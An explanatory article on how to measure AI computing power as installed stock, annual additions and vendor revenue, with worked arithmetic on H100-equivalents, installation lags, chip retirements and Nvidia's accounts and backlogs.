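# Measuring AI computing power by installed capacity, annual shipments and revenue

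## What the three measures count

AI computing power is the capacity of specialised chips, called accelerators, to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The main accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Analysts measure this capacity in three ways: by the total installed, by the amount added each quarter or year, and by chip vendors' revenue.

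Figures for all three measures exist for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that vendors had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year. It based the estimate mainly on company accounts and reported chip prices. More than 10 million of these date from 2025, since the year's entries in the table of Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to 11.2 million, with the last quarter still incomplete. Nvidia, the largest vendor, had data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion in the fiscal year from late January 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

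Vendors had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by 31 December 2025, including more than 10 million during that year. Over nearly the same twelve months, customers paid Nvidia $193.7 billion for data-centre products. Converting revenue into a number of chips requires prices and a breakdown of sales by product. Estimating how many of the chips sold are in use requires some idea of how long installation takes and how many old chips have been taken out of service.

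### Stock, flow and revenue

The terms "stock" and "flow" come from economics. Irving Fisher, an American economist, explained them in *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906) with the example of wheat. The contents of a granary at noon on 1 January 1906 are a stock. The wheat that workers hoist into the granary in a week is a flow, and so is the wheat that New York exported during 1905. Fisher complained that the word "wealth" alone could mean either a stock or a flow, and "compute", the usual word for AI computing power, is ambiguous in the same way.

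He added that one number fully specifies a stock, but a flow needs two: the amount and the length of time over which it ran. This is easy to forget when reading chip statistics. Dividing the amount by the time gives the rate.

Fisher then defined capital as a stock of wealth at an instant and income as a flow of services through a period. A critic in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* called the paired definitions "quite useless for the purpose in view", but that dispute was about the meaning of capital. The difference between a quantity at an instant and a quantity over a period holds whichever side was right.

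For AI chips the definitions come out as follows.

- The **stock** is the total computing power in existence at a given date. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), and the figure means little without the date.
- The **flow**, or additions, is the computing power added during a given period, in H100e per quarter or per year.
- **Revenue** is the money a vendor records as earned in a period, in dollars per quarter or per year. It is a flow too, but of dollars.

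The amount of computing power per dollar of revenue varies by chip. At the average prices in Epoch AI's table, a billion dollars bought about 40,000 H100e as H100s ($25,000 each) or about 68,000 H100e as the newer B200s ($37,000 each). A vendor can therefore deliver far more computing power on flat revenue when its customers switch to the newer chip.

Fisher's rule about duration matters most for revenue, because companies report it by the quarter. Nvidia (2026) announced data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026. That is a rate of $356 billion a year, 1.8 times the $193.7 billion of the previous fiscal year. Without this conversion, the quarterly figure would look like a drop to less than half of the previous year's revenue.

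Figures for installed capacity can mislead when readers mistake the date they cover. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI gave a total of 20 million for the end of 2025. The January estimate relied on Nvidia figures that ended in October 2025, because Nvidia did not publish its accounts for the quarter to late January until 25 February. The two totals therefore do not conflict, and the difference between them does not represent growth between January and May.

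Epoch AI also uses "stock" more loosely. The January announcement describes its subject as "the global stock of AI compute", and the *AI chip production* page refers to "total available computing capacity", but according to the notes to that page, the data cover sales, not deployments. Epoch AI adds up everything sold since a start date (2022 for Nvidia) and subtracts nothing for chips that are still in crates or already scrapped. These cumulative sales approximate the stock fairly well while most chips are young, but they differ from installed capacity, which includes only working chips in a data centre with power.

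### How to calculate an H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in computing power for a plain count to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a weakened chip that it designed for China under American export rules, and about 329,000 H100s and H200s. Although Nvidia sold more H20s, they provided 54,000 H100e of computing power, about a sixth as much as the H100s and H200s.

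The conversion behind these numbers is a single ratio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the denominator as 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second. A Google TPU v7 has a peak of about 2.3 times that, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The same number of Nvidia B200s would count as about 2.5 million H100e, Amazon Trainium2s as 670,000, and H20s as 150,000.

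The figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second is calculated without running a program. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* gives the steps for 16-bit numbers. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each performs 1,024 operations per tick of the chip's clock, so the whole chip performs 540,672. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, that is about 989 trillion operations per second. Halving the width of the numbers to 8 bits doubles the rate to 1,979 trillion. The figure is therefore a ceiling, which a chip would reach only if every tensor core were busy on every tick.

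It depends on two conventions, each of which changes the count by a factor of two. The first is to use the "dense" rating. Nvidia doubles the rating of its chips for data with "structured sparsity", in which two of every four values are zero. Lockwood points out that the chip then has half as much arithmetic to do, rather than doing twice as much. Comparing one vendor's sparse rating with another's dense rating would therefore make the first chip look twice as strong as it is. The second convention is to count a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, as two operations. Higham (2023), a numerical analyst, recounts that the original definition treated this pair as one operation, and that it became two after a textbook changed its definition in 1989. Lockwood's 1,024 operations per tick are 512 such pairs.

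The H100e is based on chips' rated specifications, and chips with equal ratings can perform quite differently on real models. But it provides a common unit for every vendor's chips, which neither chip counts nor dollars can do.

### Operations per second and operations

Capacity in H100e describes the stock of chips, even though it is measured in operations per second. A chip has this rate at any instant, whether or not anyone is using it, just as a power station has a rating in megawatts while it stands idle. The operations that the chips carry out over a year are work done with the stock, and correspond to the station's megawatt-hours.

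Fisher also wrote that a house is capital and the shelter it gives is income. Services such as shelter can exist only as flows. A data centre full of accelerators is like the house because its unused operations can't be stored for later.

Suppose a company runs one million H100e for a year at an average of 40 per cent of their peak rate, a figure assumed for this example.

1. Capacity: 1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.0 × 10²¹ operations per second.
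2. Most work possible in a year of 31.5 million seconds: about 6.2 × 10²⁸ operations.
3. Work done at 40 per cent utilisation: about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

For scale, Epoch AI has put the training of xAI's model Grok 4, at the time the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The year's work in the example equals fifty such runs. If utilisation fell to 20 per cent the work would halve, to twenty-five runs, and the stock would still be one million H100e. (The comparison takes the 8-bit rate throughout. Training in 16-bit numbers would proceed at half the speed.)

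When the stock grows during the year, the total work depends on its average size. If the company starts the year with one million H100e and adds chips at a steady pace to reach three million by the end, the average is two million, which gives 5.0 × 10²⁸ operations at 40 per cent. Using the year-end figure for the whole year would give 7.5 × 10²⁸, which is 50 per cent too high.

Additions to capacity are measured in operations per second per year. "Per second" refers to the speed of the chips, and "per year" to the period in which vendors sold them.

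The abbreviation "flops" can mean an amount of work or a speed. Netlib's *Terms*, a glossary slide from a long-standing library of numerical software, defines "flops" as floating-point operations and "flop/s" as operations per second, but Higham notes that "flops" is also used as the measure of computer performance. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* proposes "FLOP" for the amount and "FLOP/s" for the speed. A commenter there adds the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount despite the "per second" in its name. It is the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second does in a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

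### From order to retirement

Installed capacity, annual shipments and revenue each count a chip at a different stage between the customer's order and the chip's disposal.

| Stage | What happens | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A customer commits to buy | In none of the three |
| Manufactured | A factory makes and packages the chip | In none of the three |
| Sold | The vendor records the sale in its accounts | Revenue; the basis of most estimates of the flow |
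| Delivered | The chip arrives, ready for installation | Flow; cumulative sales |
| Installed | Technicians fit it into a data centre | Not yet in installed capacity, which also requires power |
| Powered | It has electricity and can work | Installed capacity |
| Used | It runs models | Operations carried out; no change in the stock |
| Retired | The owner removes it from service | Leaves installed capacity; stays in cumulative sales |

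The stages do not always come in this order. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia may record revenue before the cloud company that will run the chips receives them, because some chips go first to manufacturers who build them into servers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) mentions two further gaps. One is between the packaging of Amazon's Trainium chips and the shipment of servers that contain them. The other is between when AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators on the open market, records a sale and when the chips go online.

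Accounts also appear late. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI observed that Nvidia had recently begun to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, but Nvidia's latest accounts, for the quarter to July, contained no Rubin sales.

Chips that a company designs for itself fit the table less well. Google designs the TPU but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, a semiconductor firm, so the sale appears in Broadcom's revenue. Amazon does much more of the work on Trainium in-house. It reported that its "Trainium2 revenue" had grown 150 per cent in a quarter of 2025, but You and colleagues explain that this revenue was rent from cloud customers. It belongs in the "used" row of the table, and adding it to Nvidia's chip sales would mix rent with purchase prices. For this reason, You and colleagues based their estimate of the number of Trainium chips on the size of Amazon's data centres.

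When the market grows this fast, the number of chips delivered can far exceed the number running. Vendors had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Later rows in the table use evidence from the data centres themselves. Epoch AI tracks individual sites, partly through satellite images, and in September 2026 its *AI data centers* page listed 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Some companies also disclose their electrical capacity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Capacity in gigawatts at a given date is a stock, like capacity in H100e. OpenAI's figure includes computing power it rents from cloud companies, so any count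 of what those companies own should include the same chips.

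## The arithmetic that links additions, totals and spending

The stock of computing power changes in only two ways: new chips arrive and old ones leave.

stock at the end of a period = opening stock + additions − retirements

National statisticians use the same rule to estimate a country's stock of machinery and buildings, which they can rarely count directly. *Measuring Capital* (2009), an OECD manual for statistical offices, calls this the perpetual inventory method. It adds up past investment, then corrects for "retirement and efficiency loss".

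Chips counted in H100e need no efficiency correction. The unit depends on the chip's rating, so an H100 counts as one H100e throughout its service, even though its resale price falls considerably. The OECD illustrates the difference with a six-month-old car that works as well as a new one but sells at a 20 per cent discount. That loss of value is depreciation, which is not part of the rule's retirement term.

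### Rising totals with flat or falling additions

Suppose vendors start from nothing and sell 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of computing power in four successive years, and no chips are retired. Installed capacity at the end of each year is then 1, 4, 13 and 40 units. The table extends this example in three ways.

| Additions after year 4 | Year 4 total | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling (81, 243, 729) | 40 | 121 (+203%) | 364 (+201%) | 1,093 (+200%) |
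| Stay at 27 | 40 | 67 (+68%) | 94 (+40%) | 121 (+29%) |
| Halve each year (13.5, 6.75, 3.4) | 40 | 53.5 (+34%) | 60.3 (+13%) | 63.6 (+6%) |

In the last row, vendors sell half as much in year 5 as in year 4, which would badly hurt most of them, yet the total still grows by a third. A rising total shows only that more computing power arrived than left, not that additions are rising. Readers can check whether additions rose by comparing the total's yearly increases in units. The increase is 27 in year 4, and in year 5 it is either 27 again or, in the last row, 13.5.

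Growth rates alone are enough to tell whether annual sales rose or fell. If the total grew by a factor of G last year, that year's additions make up 1 − 1/G of it, and repeating them this year would make the total grow by a factor of 2 − 1/G. Epoch AI estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, so if vendors sell the same amount of computing power in 2026, the total will grow by another 67 per cent. Growth of 50 per cent would mean that sales had fallen by a quarter.

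Retirement of old chips eventually stops the total from rising. If each chip in the example lasts four years and 27 units are added every year, the total rises to 66, 90 and then 108. It stays at 108 because 27 units are retired each year as 27 are added. If additions instead halve each year, the total peaks at about 56 in year 6 and then falls.

### Steady growth

The rule gives simple formulas when additions have grown by the same factor g every year for a long time. Call the latest year's additions A. The year before, vendors added A/g, the year before that A/g², and so on back. With no retirements the sum is

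total = A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

The faster additions grow, the larger the share of the total that is less than a year old. When additions triple every year, the total is 1.5 times the last year's additions, so two-thirds of it is less than a year old. When additions grow by 30 per cent a year, the total is 4.3 times the last year's additions, and the share falls to 23 per cent.

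When additions are 27, the formula gives a total of 40.5, slightly more than the 40 in the example. The difference arises because the example starts with no chips, whereas steady growth implies that some already existed. With an opening stock of 0.5, the totals become 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, each exactly three times the one before.

The OECD working paper *Sensitivity of capital and MFP measurement to asset depreciation patterns* (Pionnier, Zinni and Baret, 2023) gives a more general formula for assets that leave the stock at a constant rate. If additions grow by a factor of g and a share δ of the stock leaves each year, the total is g/(g − 1 + δ) times the latest year's additions. Retiring a tenth of the chips every year would lower the multiple from 1.5 to 1.43 at threefold growth, and from 4.3 to 3.25 at 30 per cent growth.

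When growth is steady, total capacity and additions grow by the same factor. Epoch AI relies on this when it fits a trend to the computing power sold each quarter and presents the result, 3.3 times a year, as the growth of total capacity. The two rates differ when growth speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the total tripled while additions grew 2.7-fold. Additions had grown faster before that, roughly sixfold in 2023, so the total at the start of 2025 was small compared with what vendors were selling. After such a slowdown, the total's growth rate takes some years to fall to that of additions.

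A growth factor converts into a doubling time as follows:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

A growth factor of 3.3 a year gives a doubling time of 7 months, 2.5 gives 9 months, and 1.3 gives 32 months. The doubling time applies only to the quantity that g describes. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", describes the amount sold per quarter, not total capacity. In the example with additions fixed at 27, the total still doubles from 40 to 80 in about a year and a half.

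### The effect of lags and retirements

Suppose every chip starts work T years after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones that vendors had sold by T years ago, when cumulative sales were smaller by a factor of g^T:

running total = cumulative sales ÷ g^T

Vendors had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Assuming threefold annual growth, the formula gives 15.2 million running with a one-quarter lag and 11.5 million with a two-quarter lag. Both are close to Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million and 12 million, which it based on sales up to one and two quarters before the end of 2025.

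A constant lag reduces the running total but doesn't change its growth rate, because it divides every year's total by the same number. But if the lag changes, the growth rate changes too. For example, if the lag shrank from six months to three over a year in which sales grew threefold, the running total would grow almost fourfold. Lags can shrink in practice. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a shorter installation time in late 2025 than in the spring.

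Retirement works the same way from the other end. If every chip leaves service L years after its sale, everything older than L years has gone, and the share of cumulative sales that has retired is

retired share = g^−L

This is 1/81, or about 1 per cent, for threefold growth a year and a life of four years. For growth of 30 per cent a year and the same life, it is about 35 per cent. The table lists the formulas.

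| Yearly growth factor (g) | Total as a multiple of last year's additions | Share of sales not yet running, six-month lag | Share of sales retired, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 42% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 37% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 29% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 12% | 35% |

When growth is fast, the lag matters a great deal and retirement hardly matters, while the reverse is true when growth is slow. Multiplying cumulative sales by g^−T × (1 − g^−L) applies both corrections, with the service life counted from first use. With a six-month lag and a four-year life, 57 per cent of all chips sold are in service at either threefold or 30 per cent annual growth. The match is a coincidence. At threefold growth nearly all the missing chips are waiting for installation, whereas at 30 per cent most of them have retired.

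Epoch AI leaves old chips in its sales totals because computing power grows far faster than chips "depreciate" (retire, in the terms used here). This is reasonable at recent growth rates, but it would stop being reasonable after a few years of slow growth. In a worked example in the OECD manual, investment rises and falls for sixteen years without growing much, the assets last eight years on average, and retirements remove 31 per cent of the cumulative total. If investment had tripled every year and every asset had lasted exactly eight years, retirements would have removed less than 0.02 per cent.

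The retirement formula's one weakness is that it assumes all chips last equally long. Suppose half of them last two years and half last six. The average is still four years, but at threefold growth the retired share is 5.6 per cent instead of 1.2, because the chips that fail early come from recent batches, which are much larger. The effect is still small, but it means that the average service life is not quite enough to calculate retirements.

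### The missing opening stock

A running total of sales can overstate growth if it omits computing power that existed before the count began. Suppose the world has 10 units of computing power, and vendors add 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. The total goes from 10 to 20 to 40, so it doubles in the second year. An analyst who counts only sales from the first year onward gets totals of 10 and 30, and concludes that computing power tripled.

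The error always makes growth look too fast, because it subtracts the same amount from the small early totals as from the larger later ones. The distortion shrinks as the total grows. If vendors add 40 in the third year, the true total doubles again, to 80, while the analyst's total rises from 30 to 70, a factor of 2.3. If the true total doubles once more the next year, the analyst's factor falls to 2.1.

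An older Epoch AI table of Nvidia chips goes back further than 2022, when Epoch AI's newer sales series begins, so it shows roughly how large the error from leaving out earlier chips is. In units of 10²⁰ operations per second, its entries add up to about 3.3 at the end of 2021, 8.5 at the end of 2022, 14.2 at the end of 2023 and 39.0 at the end of 2024. The total thus grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024. A series starting in January 2022 would in effect subtract 3.3 from each later total, which raises the factors to 2.1 and 3.3. The old chips were only about 8 per cent of the total by the end of 2024, so omitting them has little effect on today's level but a larger effect on growth rates measured from 2022.

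Something similar happens when a series adds vendors partway through. Epoch AI's newer data cover Nvidia and Google from 2022, but AMD, Amazon and the Chinese firm Huawei only from 2024. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, the computing power in the table rises by 73 per cent, but by only 30 per cent for Nvidia and Google alone. The rest of the increase comes from the wider coverage, since the other three were already making chips before 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect on its growth rate minimal, because it puts these vendors at less than 10 per cent of production in early 2024. That is hard to reconcile with its own table, where they account for about 25 per cent of the quarter's H100e. Still, a single jump of this size affects a four-year trend much less than it affects a comparison of two adjacent quarters.

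An analyst can try to fill the gap by assuming that additions grew at a steady rate before the records began. In the example above, additions double from 10 to 20, so the analyst would assume that vendors added 5 in the year before the records start, 2.5 in the year before that, and so on. These add up to 10, which is correct only because the assumption holds in this example.

Pionnier and colleagues tested the method on American investment records, which go back to 1901. They treated the records as if they began in 1995 and estimated earlier investment by assuming it had grown at the average rate of the first twenty years they kept. The resulting stock of buildings and other structures was 26 times the official figure for 1995 and still 16 times the official figure for 2005. The assumed growth rate was far below the true rate for earlier decades, so the method greatly overestimated past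 investment. It was much more accurate for computers, software and other short-lived assets, where the estimate was 1.2 times the official figure in 1995 and 1.1 times in 2005.

AI chips resemble the computers more than the buildings, so a mistake about the distant past does limited damage. An analyst is also more likely to make the opposite mistake and estimate too small an opening stock. Projecting the sixfold growth of 2023 backwards would put the opening stock at 1.2 times the previous year's additions. Using a factor of 2.4, about how fast Nvidia's total grew in 2021 according to the older table, would put it at 1.7 times. The estimate based on 2023 would therefore be about 30 per cent too small, and part of the exaggeration in the growth rate would remain.

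### From spending to computing power

Money enters the calculation through the additions. The computing power that customers add in a year equals what they spend on chips multiplied by the computing power they get per dollar, so the growth factors multiply too:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of computing power per dollar

Suppose customers spend $100 million in one year and get one unit of computing power per million dollars, so they add 100 units. If they spend $170 million the next year and each dollar buys 30 per cent more, they add 221 units. The 70 and 30 per cent increases multiply, so additions grow by 121 per cent rather than 100. If spending stays at $100 million and each dollar buys 30 per cent more, they add 130 units. If spending falls to $80 million and each dollar buys 25 per cent more, they still add 100 units, so a vendor's revenue can fall by 20 per cent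 while the computing power it delivers stays the same. If vendors instead raise prices by half and customers spend $150 million, revenue grows by 50 per cent but additions stay at 100 units.

The second factor jumps when customers move to a new generation of chips, such as from H100s to B200s, and then may barely change until the next generation.

Epoch AI has used the formula for a rough forecast. It combined growth in AI spending of about 70 per cent a year with a historical improvement in cost-effectiveness of about 30 per cent a year, and expected computing capacity to grow roughly two to three times. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives about 2.2, which is strictly the growth in annual additions rather than in the total. If the total tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, vendors sold about 13.3 million that year. Sales 2.2 times as large in 2026 would bring the total to about 49 million, 2.5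 times the 2025 figure. The growth in additions and the growth in the total therefore differ, though both fall within Epoch AI's range.

The formula fits 2025 less neatly. Additions grew 2.7-fold, while the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies grew by 70 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that computing power per dollar improved by almost 60 per cent, twice the historical rate. Some of that improvement may be real, because customers moved to new chips in 2025. But capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment, and these companies are not the only buyers, so some of the gap may arise because the two figures cover different purchases.

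Additions can also be split into the number of chips and the computing power per chip, without any prices. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 21 per cent more powerful. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, combines worldwide chip production growing by a factor of 1.65 a year with chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, and concludes that the total stock grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Again, the product is the growth of additions. The stock would grow at the same pace only if additions had already been growing at that pace for some time.

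Epoch AI remarks that the stock of computing power could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and the rule at the start of this section can be used to calculate how fast. The calculation again starts from a total of 20 million H100e and sales of 13.3 million in 2025, ignores retirements, and holds spending at its 2025 level. If computing power per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, the total grows by 87 per cent in 2026, 60 per cent in 2027 and 49 per cent in 2028, reaching 89 million. If chips stop improving, it grows by 67, 40 and 29 per cent in those years, reaching 60 million. With the 30 per cent improvement, customers could cut their spending by 23 per cent a year and still add 13.3 million H100e annually.

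## Company accounts: what revenue and capital spending record

The spending figures in these formulas come mainly from company accounts. Nvidia's accounts matter most because it sells nearly all its accelerators to other companies and so records a sale for almost every chip.

### The parts of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia (2026) reported total revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year to 25 January 2026, including $193.7 billion from data-centre products. Estimates of AI computing power leave out the rest, which came from graphics cards for games, workstations, cars and other uses. In the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, total revenue was $115.8 billion and data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion.

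Nvidia's data-centre revenue has two parts, compute and networking. Compute covers accelerators and the ordinary processors (CPUs) and server parts that Nvidia sells with them. Networking covers the cables, switches and other equipment that connect the chips.

| Period | Data centre ($ billion) | Compute | Networking | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (to January 2023) | 15.0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 75% |
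| Fiscal 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 | 8.6 | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 | 13.0 | 89% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 193.7 | about 162 | about 31 | 84% |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 80% |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | 89.0 | about 71.5 | about 17.5 | 80% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | 107.6 | – | – | – |

Epoch AI compiled the figures up to October 2025, and the later figures come from Nvidia. The entries marked "about" are based on growth rates Nvidia announced for compute and networking.

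Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 68 per cent in fiscal 2026, but compute revenue rose by only about 59 per cent, because networking revenue more than doubled. In the quarter to October 2025, compute revenue was 56 per cent higher than a year earlier and networking revenue 162 per cent higher, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia reported increases of 77 per cent in compute and 199 per cent in networking. An analyst who divided all data-centre revenue by a price per chip would count switches and cables as chips and overstate growth in the number of chips.

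The split between compute and networking revenue has become harder to follow since spring 2026, when Nvidia began dividing data-centre revenue by customer instead. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Fortune (2026) reports $48.7 billion for Hyperscale and $40.3 billion for ACIE in the quarter to July, both including networking. Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" accounting segment, which had revenue of $106 billion in the latest quarter, is also easy to mistake for compute alone.

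Even Nvidia's compute revenue includes more than accelerator sales. Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion for compute as a whole, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent. Revenue from other server parts is harder to separate. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s and some networking costs 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and receive the money for the extra parts. Epoch AI concludes from a 2023 estimate that these parts accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

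That share may have grown since. Nvidia's customers now mostly buy Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in racks of 72 with CPUs and networking built in. Nvidia also sells CPUs on their own. It said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue from its Grace CPU exceeded $5 billion in the year to July 2026. This was under 2 per cent of data-centre revenue, but Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

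### Fiscal years and 14-week quarters

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 fell almost entirely in calendar 2025. Data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 was $193.7 billion. Using that figure for calendar 2026 would greatly understate the year's revenue, since the three fiscal quarters from late January to late October 2026 alone brought in $271.8 billion.

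The same mistake can occur with quarters. OpenCapital, a website that republishes company filings, labels Nvidia's (2026) filing for the three months to 26 July as "Q3 2026", although more than two-thirds of those days fell in the second calendar quarter.

The number of weeks in a quarter also varies. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, and its last quarter has 14 instead of the usual 13. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is 12 per cent more than in the quarter before, but revenue per week would rise only 4 per cent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The following quarter will have 13 weeks again, so comparing quarterly totals will then understate growth in weekly revenue.

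### When a sale enters the accounts

American accounting rules require a vendor to record revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, not when the customer places the order or when the chips start running.

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2026 included no revenue from Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell, because production shipments began only in August. Yet when Nvidia (2026) published those accounts on 26 August, it listed five cloud companies already running Rubin racks, including CoreWeave and Microsoft. Rubin revenue first appeared on 17 November, in the accounts for the quarter to October, at nearly $20 billion, or 19 per cent of data-centre revenue. Anyone relying on the accounts alone would therefore have counted no Rubin shipments for more than three months.

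Suppliers can also record revenue before customers start using the systems. Nvidia reported that its hyperscale customers took about a month to bring Rubin systems into production, half as long as for the previous generation. A system delivered in mid-October would therefore count towards revenue in the quarter to 25 October but enter production in the next quarter.

Inventories on the balance sheet give some evidence of future shipments. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventories on 26 July, up from $21.4 billion in January, and attributed the latest increase to preparation for Rubin. This is what the goods cost Nvidia, not what customers will pay. Goods sold in the quarter to July had cost $24.1 billion, so the inventories would have lasted about 17 weeks at that pace. They are a poor basis for counting chips because they include memory and other parts as well as finished chips, but they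 rose before Nvidia recorded its first Rubin sale.

Customers usually pay later still. They owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July, equal to about 60 days of sales. Nvidia had given some large customers longer to pay. Its operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash that quarter, less than half the previous quarter's amount, while revenue grew by 18 per cent. Cash flow is therefore a worse guide than revenue to how many chips Nvidia shipped.

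### Orders, backlogs and commitments

Years can pass between an order and the revenue from it. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another two million GPUs between then and July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Nvidia could have made this announcement before any of those GPUs had been built, delivered or counted in its revenue.

Nvidia also put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" up to 2030 at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. It estimates that it can earn $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin, so the 12 gigawatts would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion, compared with its data-centre revenue of $278 billion in the year to July 2026. But some of the 12 gigawatts is still only planned, and some of the chips may already be counted in past revenue. The total may also overlap with Amazon's two million GPUs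 if OpenAI rents some of those.

When manufacturing capacity limits supply, new orders mainly add to the backlog instead of increasing deliveries. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for fiscal 2028 and said that supply, not demand, was the limit. In November it raised the forecast to 75 per cent, citing stronger demand and the extra manufacturing capacity it expected to secure.

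Some expected sales never happen. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, after the American government restricted exports of its H20 chip to China. The charge covered chips already made, and parts Nvidia had agreed to buy, for customers it could no longer supply.

The largest figure in Nvidia's November results is $390 billion of "supply and capacity commitments", up from $119 billion six months earlier. These are Nvidia's own promises to buy memory, other components and manufacturing capacity, though they are easy to mistake for customers' orders for chips. Tom's Hardware also gives a total of $540 billion in commitments, which equals the $390 billion plus $32 billion of agreements with AI clouds and $118 billion of possible losses on guarantees. The latter two amounts are not customers' orders for chips either.

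Supply commitments can still help to test a revenue forecast. Nvidia expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in fiscal 2028.

1. Revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, plus the $130 billion forecast for the fourth, comes to about $424 billion.
2. Growth of 75 per cent would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion.
3. Nvidia expects to keep 72 to 73 per cent of that after the cost of the goods, so the goods would cost about $204 billion.

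Nvidia has already committed to buy roughly as much as its forecast requires. The match is partly coincidence, since Nvidia can buy parts one year and sell them the next, and will no doubt sign more contracts.

Cloud companies also have backlogs, which are payments customers have promised for future services. Nvidia puts the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion, but only part of that money will reach chip vendors.

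### How much computing power a dollar buys

The table compares six chips by price per H100e, which is each chip's approximate price divided by its rating. The B300's price is the middle of Epoch AI's range of $38,000 to $49,000, and its 8-bit rating is the same as the B200's.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
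| Nvidia H20 | $11,400 | 0.15 | $76,000 | 88,000 | 13,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 | 23,000 | 59,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 | 250,000 | 165,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | 83,000 | 192,000 |

A billion dollars spent on TPU v7s buys nearly five times as much computing power as the same amount spent on H100s, and more than three times as much as on B300s. Vendors' revenues are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power each delivers.

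A newer chip can also cost more per H100e than the one it replaces. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which is valuable for running large models but adds nothing to the H100e count. When customers switched from B200s to B300s, each dollar bought about 14 per cent less computing power by this measure. The H20 is the extreme case because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed severely but left it plenty of memory. Chinese customers paid five times as much per H100e for it as buyers of the B200 did for theirs.

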